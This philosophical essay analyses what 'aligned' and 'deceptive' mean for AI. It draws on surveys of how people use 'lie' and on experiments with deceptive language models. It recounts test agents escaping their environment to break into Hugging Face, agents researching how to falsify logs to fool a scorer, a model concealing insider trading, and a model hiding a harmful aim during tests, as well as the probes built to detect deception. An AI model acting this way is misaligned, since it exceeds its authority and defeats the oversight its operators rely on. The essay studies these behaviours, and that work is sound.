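*Social judiciousness* concerns systems as people actually use them. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, such as polarisation. A system can therefore be misaligned even if it is exactly what the company wanted to build.

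Under the *takeover avoidance* definition, an advanced system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear is that a system cleverer than people would hide such an aim until nobody could stop it.

Jha and colleagues give only a sufficient condition for misalignment in the last two cases ("misaligned *if*"). The table compares their conditions with Christiano's definition as if the conditions were also necessary.

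| Case | Christiano | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Aligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| A model invents a reference while trying to find a real one | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, if it adds to misinformation | Aligned |
| A recommender raises clicks, as its developers want, and polarises users | Aligned with the developers, if it is trying to do what they want | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned only if it aims at polarisation or some other bad effect |
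| A system does every task perfectly while hiding a harmful aim | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned, until it causes harm | Misaligned |

According to Jha and colleagues, these ideals compete with each other. Their main example is hallucination. People who worry about misinformation have good reason to reduce it, but those who worry about takeover may object, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent, and they think the danger comes from competent systems with bad aims. For example, a model that understands its own situation better could evade oversight more effectively, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

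For example, suppose a model has a harmful aim and hides it whenever it thinks it is being tested. At first, it fails to recognise a test 40% of the time, so its chance of hiding the aim throughout ten independent tests is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If training that makes the model more accurate also reduces this error rate to 5%, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Training that would make an honest model more useful would therefore make this one much harder to catch.

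These numbers are invented. Jha and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities that would help a model to scheme, and they list this as a question for future experiments. They also accept that some work, such as removing harmful material from the training data, serves several ideals at once.

They draw a stronger conclusion from the conflict, that no single ideal could unify the three. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at the same time. But a system could be accurate, harmless to society and free of hidden aims at once. The conflict is between the means of achieving these ideals. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, and we don't infer from this that there is no single concept of health. We still have to decide how much liver damage is acceptable. Similarly, anyone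 who uses a broad concept of alignment has to decide how much risk of takeover to accept in exchange for less misinformation.

Part of the disagreement is about how plausible an AI takeover is, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on a definition of "aligned". Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it implausible. The choice of definition may still affect which projects get money and attention, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued about "AI safety".

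### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classes the event among "misalignment incidents" in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

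Others saw nothing misaligned. Mogull (2026) writes in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the system acted to achieve its defined objective. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that he thought the models had found an unexpected way to pursue the goal they had been set but hadn't deviated from it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). But Nolan counts the behaviour as a type of misalignment because the models did something their users hadn't intended.

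Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the target. If the target is a good score on the test, the agents pursued it with great determination. According to OpenAI, they misunderstood how the test worked and gained nothing from the break-in, but this only makes them like the assistant who bought apples. If the target is to do the assigned task within its limits, they plainly missed it. Mogull and METR could both be right, since they have different targets in mind.

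The choice between these targets isn't arbitrary, though, because people who set a test usually want to know whether someone can do the task, and care about the score only as a sign of that. If a student breaks into the school office to find out how an exam will be marked, nobody would say that he did exactly what the teacher asked.

Christiano's definition depends on whether the agents were trying to do what OpenAI wanted, so it matters what they knew. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Großmann quotes one that wrote that the attack was out of scope, then carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This is more like entering a neighbour's orchard when you know H has forbidden it than like buying apples by mistake. So by Christiano's definition the agents were misaligned, if their written reasoning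 is a fair guide to what they were trying to do.

By the standard of task reliability, they were misaligned too. Social judiciousness is harder to apply, because one break-in isn't a trend in society. But this ideal also covers the people and institutions around the model, which allows another criticism. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport denies that any agent went rogue and blames OpenAI's carelessness, on the grounds that these systems are designed to hack into servers. If x is the whole arrangement, including the company's precautions, carelessness can make it misaligned.

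If alignment means takeover avoidance, it is less certain whether the agents were aligned. They caused an undesirable effect, but they did so to pass a test, not to serve some larger aim. In July, Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign that they had tried to mislead their users. That assessment looks too generous, because METR reported in August that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the test's scorer. This is closer to the concealment that people who fear a takeover have in mind, but it is still far from a plan to take over.

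A yes-or-no verdict hides such differences. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes like the car wash advice.

Classification can also affect what a company does next. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the break-in at Hugging Face through its process for security incidents, but treated a separate episode, in which its agents edited a wiki, as a matter for misalignment research. The break-in was both a security incident and a case of misalignment. The two categories can overlap because the first depends on an event's effect on computer systems and the second on what somebody wanted.

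### Großmann's case against the definition

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, for three main reasons.

Judging a system by its results creates a problem of hindsight. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so after a disaster people can always say that the outcome was "unintended" and the system therefore misaligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. As far as anyone knew at the time, the system did what its developers wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, the system could count as misaligned under a definition based on consequences, decades after it had finished its work.

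Setting the target in advance avoids the hindsight problem. Großmann recommends this himself, and compares it to negligence law, in which courts ask what a person could have known when she acted. The break-in at Hugging Face meets this condition, because the limits of the agents' tasks were in place before anyone knew what would happen. The hindsight problem is therefore a good objection to careless use of the word "alignment", but not to defining alignment as agreement with a stated target.

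The second reason is that people's values differ, which affects even narrow targets. Großmann describes how Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from a program's representation of words. They had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

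It can also be impossible to combine values in an obvious way. Suppose three flatmates vote on what their household robot should put first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quiet | Cleanliness | Low cost |
| Ben | Cleanliness | Low cost | Quiet |
| Cleo | Low cost | Quiet | Cleanliness |

Ana and Cleo prefer quiet to cleanliness, Ana and Ben prefer cleanliness to low cost, and Ben and Cleo prefer low cost to quiet. Whichever the robot puts first, two of the three people would prefer one of the others. So "aligned with what the majority wants" doesn't identify any behaviour here.

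Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have suggested aligning AI systems with principles that a fair process produces, instead of looking for the correct values. Großmann considers this more plausible but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the correct values with that of defining a fair process. That is true, but people can often agree on a process when they disagree about the result, as when they hold an election to decide who should govern. The flatmates could agree to take turns choosing, which would give the robot a definite target every day. Someone who thinks the process was unfair can say that the robot has the wrong target and still accept that it is aligned with that target.

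The fact that values change, Großmann's last reason, needn't prevent a definition. "Older than the prime minister" has an exact meaning, even though different people satisfy it when the prime minister changes. Similarly, we can say that a system is aligned with the values people hold at a given time.

However, an AI system may itself cause people's preferences to change. A news app might show its users angrier articles every month until they come to prefer them, so that it ends up giving them exactly what they want. If the target is the preferences they had before they installed the app, the app is misaligned, which seems right. But if they had changed their minds because the app taught them something true, we would want it to follow their new preferences. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and we can't learn that by fixing the target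 in advance or adding a date to it. This seems to me the strongest part of Großmann's argument, although it is an objection to particular targets and not to the relation of being aligned with one.

### Exact definitions that nobody can check

Großmann separately claims that alignment isn't solvable even when we can specify the target, based partly on a computer science proof by Agarwal. The proof is that no general procedure can decide whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every possible input, if the system is powerful enough to run any computer program. Results like this aren't evidence that "aligned" has no definition, though they are easily mistaken for it.

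The halting problem shows why they aren't. A program halts on an input if it eventually stops instead of running forever. That definition is exact. Yet no program can tell us, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt, as an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 proves:

1. Suppose there were a checker that always gave the right answer.
2. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
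3. Now give D its own text. If the checker answers that D halts, D runs forever, and if it answers that D runs forever, D stops. Either way the checker is wrong, so there can't be one.

We could define a system as aligned if it never sends an email to an address outside an approved list. Under this definition, a system that runs some program P and then sends a forbidden email is misaligned if and only if P halts. A checker that always gave the right answer about alignment would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

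This proof works only because the definition of "aligned" is exact. If it were unclear what counted as aligned, the proof couldn't establish that a checker's answer was wrong. Every undecidability result starts from a term that has necessary and sufficient conditions, so these results can't show that a term lacks them.

We can also infer little about any particular system from worst-case results. For example, it is easy to check that a program with no network connection never sends a forbidden email. Großmann notes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He also separates his claim about definition from his claim about guarantees.

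LaCroix doesn't separate them so sharply. On his account, the alignment problem can arise either because a system's objective differs from the true objective of its principal (the person or group it acts for) or because the system and its principal have unequal information. He writes that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor its outputs. A developer could therefore make a system aligned by installing a better monitor, even if the system went on behaving exactly as before. This makes sense if we want to know whether people are in a position to rely on a system, but it is confusing if we want to know what the system is like. People worried about hidden aims need to be able to describe a system as aligned but impossible to verify.

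### Contested concepts and ordinary use

Someone who accepts all this might still think people will never agree on what "aligned" means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People disagree about their proper use, all sides have respectable arguments, and no argument is likely to end the dispute.

"Aligned" meets several of Gallie's conditions. It is a word of praise for something with several parts, such as obedience, honesty and concern for other people, which different users rank differently. But Gallie also wanted to distinguish a real contest from confusion, in which people use one word for two things. He therefore required the parties to trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept. For example, people on different sides of arguments about democracy may appeal to the same revolutions.

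"Aligned" probably has no exemplar. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover, and other researchers later adopted it for different purposes. Nobody has built an advanced system that all these researchers admire. Christiano's devoted human assistant is perhaps the closest thing, but a researcher who studies social harms won't admire a devoted assistant who helps a casino keep its customers gambling.

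Some of the disagreement is therefore ambiguity, which people can remove by saying which target they mean. They still disagree about which target a system ought to have. Each party can state necessary and sufficient conditions for its own use of "alignment", but lacks an argument that would persuade the others to adopt them.

Another response is that how people use the word "alignment" across human discourse fixes its meaning. Negozio (2025) takes this view in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, and holds that rigid definitions introduce loopholes. He expects that a superintelligent system that had studied everything people have written and said could work out the meaning better than any person.

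This would help if people used the word "alignment" in one way that was merely hard to put into words. But if usage leaves some cases open, as Wittgenstein thought it does with "game", there is nothing more for the system to discover about them, however intelligent it is. Negozio considers that several interpretations may be valid, and proposes to accept a proof that a system is aligned under any one of them. This leaves a large loophole, because task reliability is a well-established meaning of the word, so a system that did every task perfectly while hiding a harmful aim would pass.

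### Solving the problem without shared values

It may be possible to say what we want from alignment research without first settling what an aligned system is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, defines solving the alignment problem in terms of what happens to people. Roughly, they have solved it if

- they have avoided a takeover by AI systems that is flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests;
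- they have built superintelligent agents of the kind that could be dangerous;
- they have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI;
- they can get a significant part of those benefits from these agents.

None of these conditions requires the agents to share anyone's values. Carlsmith thinks we don't need a goal as ambitious as a system whose values we would be happy to see it pursue with unlimited power, and that this goal is unclear.

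Suppose a laboratory controls a superintelligent agent so tightly that it does excellent medical research and can't do anything else, although it would escape if it could. If people also get the other main benefits of superintelligence, this can count as solving the alignment problem under Carlsmith's definition. The agent may not be aligned under Christiano's definition, however. He regards alignment as one approach to controlling AI, and explicitly says that putting an unwilling system in a secure box is not alignment.

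Carlsmith's conditions still contain vague and evaluative words, such as "flagrantly" and "main benefits". But people with very different values can agree that some takeovers would be terrible, just as Ana, Ben and Cleo can agree that their robot shouldn't burn down the flat. The three of them can use this definition without agreeing on what the robot should prioritize.

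## Experiments and surveys on how people use the words

Philosophers often defend a definition by saying what most people would call a particular case. Psychologists and linguists can check such claims by describing the case to people and asking what they would call it. They have done this many times with "lie", which is closely related to "deceptive" and more familiar to most people than "aligned".

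### Eight stories about lying

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published the best-known study in 1981. They suggested that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive someone. Each element can be present or absent, so they wrote eight stories, one for each combination. Mary's misleading answer about Valentino comes from this study.

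| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe ate Juliet's cake and tells her he didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| John truthfully says that H.R. stepped on Dick's golf ball | No | No | No |
| Pigfat, on his way to a pool hall his mother disapproves of, tells her he is "going by the candy store", unaware that the store has moved | Yes | No | Yes |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | No | Yes | Yes |
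| Schmallowitz thanks his hostess for a "terrific party" after a dismal evening, without expecting her to believe it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mary says Valentino has been ill, which is true, but hides that she met him | No | No | Yes |
| A nurse confuses two charts and tells a doctor the wrong operation | Yes | No | No |
| Superfan calls in sick on the day of a big game, and really has food poisoning | No | Yes | No |

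According to a dissertation by the linguist Ahmad Adha, Coleman and Kay gave the stories to 71 native speakers of American English at a Californian university. Participants said whether each story contained a lie, or that they couldn't say. They also said whether they were very sure, fairly sure or not too sure that most other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the answers into a score from 1 (very sure it wasn't a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "I can't say". They excluded four people who gave the wrong answer about the cake or the golf ball, leaving 67.

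Coleman and Kay predicted that a story with all of another story's elements and at least one more would score higher. There are 19 such pairs. (Each of the three elements can be in both stories, in neither, or only in the fuller one, which makes 3³ = 27 pairs, but in 8 of these the two stories have the same elements.) In their summary, reproduced in a Japanese blog post, hellog〜英語史ブログ's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), they report that most participants scored the fuller story higher in all 19 pairs. The result was statistically significant at the 1% level in 18 of them.

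To rank the elements, they compared stories that differ in exactly two of them. For example, Katerina and Pigfat both mean to deceive, but Katerina says something true that she believes is false, and Pigfat says something false that he believes is true. If people think Katerina's statement is more of a lie than Pigfat's, belief matters more to them than falsity. Across all the comparisons, belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then falsity. Kneer (2021) reports in *Can a Robot Lie?* that 70% of participants judged that someone in Katerina's position was lying, although the statement was true.

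Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. They thought its meaning was a prototype, a typical case that other cases resemble more or less closely.

The scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. An average near the middle of the scale can mean that everybody found a story borderline, or that half of the participants were sure it was a lie and half were sure it wasn't. The second result would suggest that people have two different concepts of lying, each of which might have a sharp definition. Also, participants were asked how sure they were that others would agree, not how much of a lie each story contained, and someone with a sharp concept may still doubt that other people share it.

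Each combination of elements also had only one story, so a score may reflect some other detail of that story. For example, Superfan is supposed to have no intention to deceive, but a reader could easily think he was trying to deceive his boss. He also had a slight stomach ache when he called, so it isn't obvious that he believed he was well.

### Typical fruit and odd numbers

The idea of a prototype comes from research on typicality. People reliably rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and Rosch and Mervis noted in 1975 that these ratings predict how people perform in other tasks. To find out what makes an example typical, they asked people to list the properties of various birds, fruits, tools and so on, and looked at how often each property came up within a category, according to Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson.

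In a simplified example, apples and oranges count as sweet, round and grown on trees, strawberries count only as sweet, and olives count only as grown on trees. Three of the four fruits are then sweet, two are round and three grow on trees. If we weight each property by the number of fruits that have it, apples and oranges score 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, while strawberries and olives score 3 each. Apples and oranges are therefore the most typical, even though none of the three properties belongs to all four fruits. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of real categories also tend to have more of the widely shared properties. Such scores are a way to measure the family resemblances that Wittgenstein saw among games.

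A category can have a definition even if people rate some of its examples as better than others. In *What some concepts might not be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman asked people to rate examples of categories that have definitions, such as "odd number". A whole number is odd if and only if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so no odd number is more odd than another, but people still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

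Graded ratings therefore don't show that a word lacks a definition, since "odd number" gets graded ratings too and has one. Typicality ratings may instead reflect how easily we recognise something as a member of a category. You can see immediately that 3 is odd, but with 447 you have to look at the last digit. So we can't tell from typicality ratings whether "lie" or "fruit" has a definition.

Disagreement about membership is better evidence. *Natural categories* describes a study of 64 Princeton undergraduates, in which 30 decided whether things belonged to a category and 24 others rated how typical they were. It concludes that natural categories have no clear boundaries between members and nonmembers. People who understand the definition of "odd number" don't disagree about whether 447 is odd, but 30% of Coleman and Kay's participants didn't give the majority answer about someone like Katerina.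 This suggests that "lie" has no sharp definition that all English speakers share, though it could still have a vague one, as "bachelor" does.

### The same stories in other languages

Researchers have translated Coleman and Kay's stories into several languages. Adha's dissertation reports these orders of importance:

- Arabic speakers in Mecca gave the same order as Americans: belief, intention, falsity.
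- Spanish speakers in Ecuador and Madrid put belief first, then falsity, then intention.
- Japanese speakers put falsity first, then belief, then intention.
- Hungarian speakers put intention first, then belief, then falsity.

Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, describes an experiment with 120 Indonesian speakers, 18 of whom he excluded for wrong answers about the two clear cases. He changed some details to suit the culture, so the golf game became a chess game. The average scores were:

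| | Statement false | Statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Believed false, meant to deceive | 6.89 | 3.27 |
| Believed false, not meant to deceive | 5.25 | 1.63 |
| Not believed false, meant to deceive | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Not believed false, not meant to deceive | 4.59 | 1.24 |

False statements score higher in every row. On average, making the statement false adds 3.1 points, an intention to deceive adds 1.4, and the speaker's belief that the statement is false adds 0.7. The case of the nurse who confused the charts scored 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian participants.

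Adha suggests that belief may play no part in the Indonesian concept. This seems too strong, because belief adds 1.84 points when the statement is false and the speaker means to deceive. He also counts it against Coleman and Kay that the nurse's story, which has one element, scored higher than Katerina's, which has two. But their theory makes no prediction about that pair, because Katerina's story lacks falsity, the one element in the nurse's. The Indonesian averages match all 19 predictions the theory does make, though one difference is only 0.05.

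Some participants also seem to have judged a slightly different story from the one Adha gave them. One wrote that the nurse was lying because she pretended to know the answer when she didn't. In the story, she confused the charts, so she presumably thought she knew. If many people read the story as this participant did, the score partly reflects a pretence that Adha thought he had left out.

It is also unclear whether speakers of different languages have different concepts of lying or just lack an exact translation for "lie". Adha's dissertation cites research by Sakaba on the Japanese word *uso*, which people can use for any untrue statement without implying that the speaker did something bad. An English speaker who ranked falsity first for "untruth" and belief first for "lie" wouldn't be inconsistent. Hardin (2010) argues in *The Spanish notion of Lie* that cultural and practical considerations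 matter more than the order of the elements, especially for social lies. In Ecuador, for example, people who don't know the way to a place may still give a stranger directions to avoid seeming unhelpful. They consider this an acceptable lie.

### How the question changes the answer

Even within English, the results depend on how researchers ask. In Turri and Turri's 2015 experiment, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, and by chance she really is there. This is almost the same as Sartre's story about Ibbieta and the cemetery. Participants could answer that Jacob tried to lie and did, or that he tried to lie but only thinks he did. Only about 10% said he lied, and Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

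Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann repeated the experiment in 2016 because they thought the wording had caused this result. They made it clear that participants could choose "actually did lie" and still accept that the statement was true. According to Adha's dissertation, 81% then said that Jacob lied, or 58% when the researchers drew their attention to the truth of what he said. The proportion who said he lied rose from 10% to 81% with almost no change to the story, which is a reason not to treat a single survey as proof of what people mean by "lie".

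Surveys can also show that a philosopher's counterexample doesn't work as intended. Carson's student, who denies cheating to the dean, is supposed to lie without intending to deceive. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, tested three leading definitions of lying on cases that included "bald-faced" lies like this one, where everyone knows the truth. Kneer reports, from other studies, that most people count bald-faced lies as lies but also think the speaker intends to deceive. If so, their verdicts don't show that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, because they haven't accepted the philosopher's description of the case.

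Omissions are relevant to AI systems, since GPT-4 left the insider tip out of its report. In a study that Adha's dissertation describes, Tom's mother asks about his homework, and he mentions the English but not the maths or biology. What he says is true, but 78% of participants agreed that he had lied. However, when Weissman and Terkourafi tested 15 statements that were literally true but implied something false, participants judged 11 of them not to be lies. In one of those 11, Alex says that Sarah picked up a hammer and broke a statue. She did both, but she broke the statue by kicking it over. It is hard to find a simple rule that counts Tom's answer as a lie but not Alex's. Perhaps people expect a child to give his mother a complete answer, as a manager would expect a trader to give a complete report.

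### Can a robot lie?

Kneer studied whether people apply "lie" to robots as they do to humans. He recruited 399 people online in the United States and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed an attention or comprehension check, answered too quickly or weren't native English speakers.

Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. For some participants, Ken was an experienced employee, and for others he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". The manager either was in her office, which made Ken's statement false, or had gone out without his knowledge, which made it true. Each participant read one of the four versions and then said whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, whether he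 actually deceived the guest, and how much he was to blame.

When the statement was false, 92% said Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 143 people read the versions with a true statement, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

When the statement was true, people were clearly less willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot than to the human. Kneer's regression results imply that about 97% attributed one to the human and about 78% to the robot. When the statement was false, the figures were close, at around 83% for the human and 85% for the robot. Average blame was almost the same for humans and robots, and both received less blame when the statement was true.

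Fewer than 20% of participants thought that Ken actually deceived the guest when his statement was true. This fits the traditional view that deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief, but lying to them doesn't. Chen and colleagues' definition can count Ken's accidentally true statement as deception, as it does Ibbieta's, so the result is also evidence against that definition as an account of ordinary usage.

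The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people think existing AI systems can intend to deceive. In the story, the robot "thinks" the manager is in her office and "can take its own decision". Participants who accept this have already accepted that the robot has something like beliefs, which is much of what philosophers disagree about. They might answer differently about a chatbot if the story described only what it wrote. The experiment is also from 2021, before most people had used a system like ChatGPT.

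Other research that Kneer describes suggests that people's answers depend on the kind of question. In one study, participants treated robots much like humans in tasks that involve tracking others' beliefs, but when asked directly, they were unwilling to say that robots have minds. In another, they accepted that a robot's painting was art but denied that the robot wanted to make a painting. It isn't clear which of these answers we should use to determine whether ordinary speakers consider a robot an agent.

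People may also find some robots more deceptive than others that mislead just as effectively. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about one of three robots. One lied, one concealed an ability or internal state, and one seemed to have an ability or state that it lacked. Participants rated concealment as the most deceptive and approved of it least. Because the study used only one story for each kind of deception, we can't tell whether they objected to concealment in general or to what that robot concealed.

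### From usage to a choice of definition

Surveys like these can show that a definition doesn't match what people mean. If most people think Tom lied about his homework, a developer that counts only false assertions as lies shouldn't announce that its model never lies, because many users will conclude that the model doesn't leave out important facts either. This is a practical reason to care about similarity, Carnap's first test for a new concept.

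Surveys of word use can also prevent mistakes in collecting data. If a company asks users in several countries whether its chatbot lied to them, Indonesian users may report honest errors as lies more often than American users do, even if the chatbot behaves identically in both countries. The company could avoid this by asking separately whether the answer was false and whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to mislead them.

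But how people use a word doesn't determine which concept a safety researcher should study. The Indonesian participants gave the nurse a much higher score than the Americans did, but hospitals in both countries could prevent such errors by making the charts harder to confuse, whether or not the errors are called lies.

The same applies to counting how researchers use "agent", "aligned" or "deceptive". The result depends on which papers are included, how unclear definitions are classified, and whether the count records the definition in a paper's introduction or the one its experiment relies on. Gomez-Lavin complained that these two often differ. A careful count could show where researchers are likely to misunderstand each other, but not that the most common definition is the best one. If nine papers in ten used "aligned" to mean that a system does its tasks reliably, people worried about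 hidden aims would still need a word for a system without them.

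## Experiments on language models called deceptive or misaligned

Surveys can show which behaviours people call deceptive, but not whether those behaviours share a cause. On Boyd's account, a loose cluster of features can be a natural kind if something makes the features occur together. So if one process inside language models produced their lies, omissions and flattery, researchers could define deception by that process. If the three had separate causes, "deceptive" might be more like "noisy", a word for an effect that many unrelated things can have.

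### Four ways to misread a deceptive record

Shkolnikov describes a pair of coins, one deciding whether to trade on inside information and the other whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the result is a trade that isn't admitted. If each coin gave the guilty result 95% of the time, this would happen about 90% of the time, but the second toss would still have nothing to do with what anyone comes to believe. He therefore defines deceit partly by its cause. A system is deceitful if it misrepresents information it has, intending both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective, whether its own or one that somebody gave it.

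He describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer deceit from behaviour:

- *Deferred commitment* is treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made the choice.
- *Selection misattribution* is treating an answer as the one the model preferred when chance selected it. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software usually draws one at random using those probabilities.
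- *Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without checking that the preference depends on the advantage of misleading someone.
- *Emergence misattribution* is treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov tested for these mistakes in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so he could measure the probability of each answer before the software picked one. His paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and other people still need to repeat the experiments.

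In the first experiment, a guessing game, the experimenter showed the model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and had it reply only "DONE". A model's state depends only on the text so far, and this text was the same in every run, so the model could not have made different secret choices in different runs. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten.

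The models could stick to a secret choice stated in the prompt. When that choice was option 8, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Luo and colleagues had found that a model's answers about its secret drifted during such a game, and had interpreted this as a change in its beliefs. Shkolnikov got similar drift when there was no secret, but almost none when there was one. So a model that names 3 and later names 7 may never have had a number to lie about.

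In the second experiment, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a log with seven warnings recorded more than five. The software chose answers partly by chance, so a transcript can contain a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. The software's settings made a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one answer in five was false in those cases.

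### The trading simulation

Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 trading experiment is harder to explain by chance. Besides the insider tip, GPT-4 received an email about the firm's poor results and its need for a much better quarter. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before reporting to its superior, including "I can't admit to acting on insider information". Nothing in the coin machine corresponds to that sentence. But a model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to what produces its answers. Scheurer and colleagues also presented their result as proof that such behaviour can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

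Shkolnikov rebuilt the simulation to find out what the concealment depends on. The models played a trading system called Alpha, which had already made the trade. Its manager, Amy, then asked whether non-public information had reached it before the announcement. He measured

q = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit)),

where the two probabilities are those of the concealing and the truthful answer. For example, if a model gives "No" a probability of 0.3 and "Yes" a probability of 0.6, then q is one third.

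He found that q was higher when Amy didn't already know about the tip. The table gives the difference in percentage points. In a negatively worded question, "Yes" was the concealing answer. An example is whether Alpha had been unaware of the merger until its public announcement.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positively worded questions | 59 | 25 |
| Negatively worded questions | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

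This evidence helps distinguish a model from a pair of coins, which would fall the same way whatever Amy knew, but it isn't conclusive. To tell the models that Amy knew, the prompt said that she "knows the merger was communicated to you before it was public", which also repeats the correct answer to her question. The models may have admitted the tip more often because they had just read about it again. Shkolnikov's follow-up experiment on what the recipient knows was inconclusive. The effect also nearly disappeared for Qwen when the question was negative, which is odd if the model was trying to mislead Amy.

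Another test concerned Alpha's objective. If the models concealed the tip to maximise returns, telling them to maximise returns should reduce concealment when it loses money. With positively worded questions, this instruction instead increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's increases were 9 and 4 points. The models may have been imitating how greedy traders talk rather than working out what would make money. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did badly on questions checking their understanding of the payoffs.

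Finally, he compared two prompts. Both gave Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the tip, but only the second told it how. The extra instruction raised q by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models concealed much less when they had to devise the strategy themselves. He concludes that no experiment so far has shown that a deceptive objective was the model's own, since training or the prompt could always have supplied it.

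This standard may be impossible to meet. Every language model gets its objectives from its training and its prompts, so if those count as outside sources, no experiment could show that an objective was the model's own. People also learn to lie from others, and we still call them liars. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows someone else to supply the objective. His conclusion is therefore a reason to doubt that the models are agents in his demanding sense, but not a reason to doubt that they are deceitful.

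### Do lie detectors transfer?

Researchers can look for a common cause by training a detector on one sort of deception and testing it on another. The detector is usually a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) as input. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

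Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model that stated simple facts, sometimes after being told to be honest and sometimes after being told to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe also detected concealed insider trading and deliberate failure on tests. They tried a probe of this kind on ten other sets of deceptive and honest answers from the model Gemma 2 9B, and it did much worse.

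Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions between prompts that instructed the model Llama-3.1-70B to deceive and prompts that only gave it an incentive to do so. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies in English and tested it on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
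| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Instructed deception | Insider trading and deliberate failure | Above 0.96 |
| Luikham | Uninstructed deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Luikham | Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 0.918 |
| *Rift* | Lies in English | Lies in four other languages | 1.000 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Instructed deception | Ten sets of answers, on average | 0.689 |
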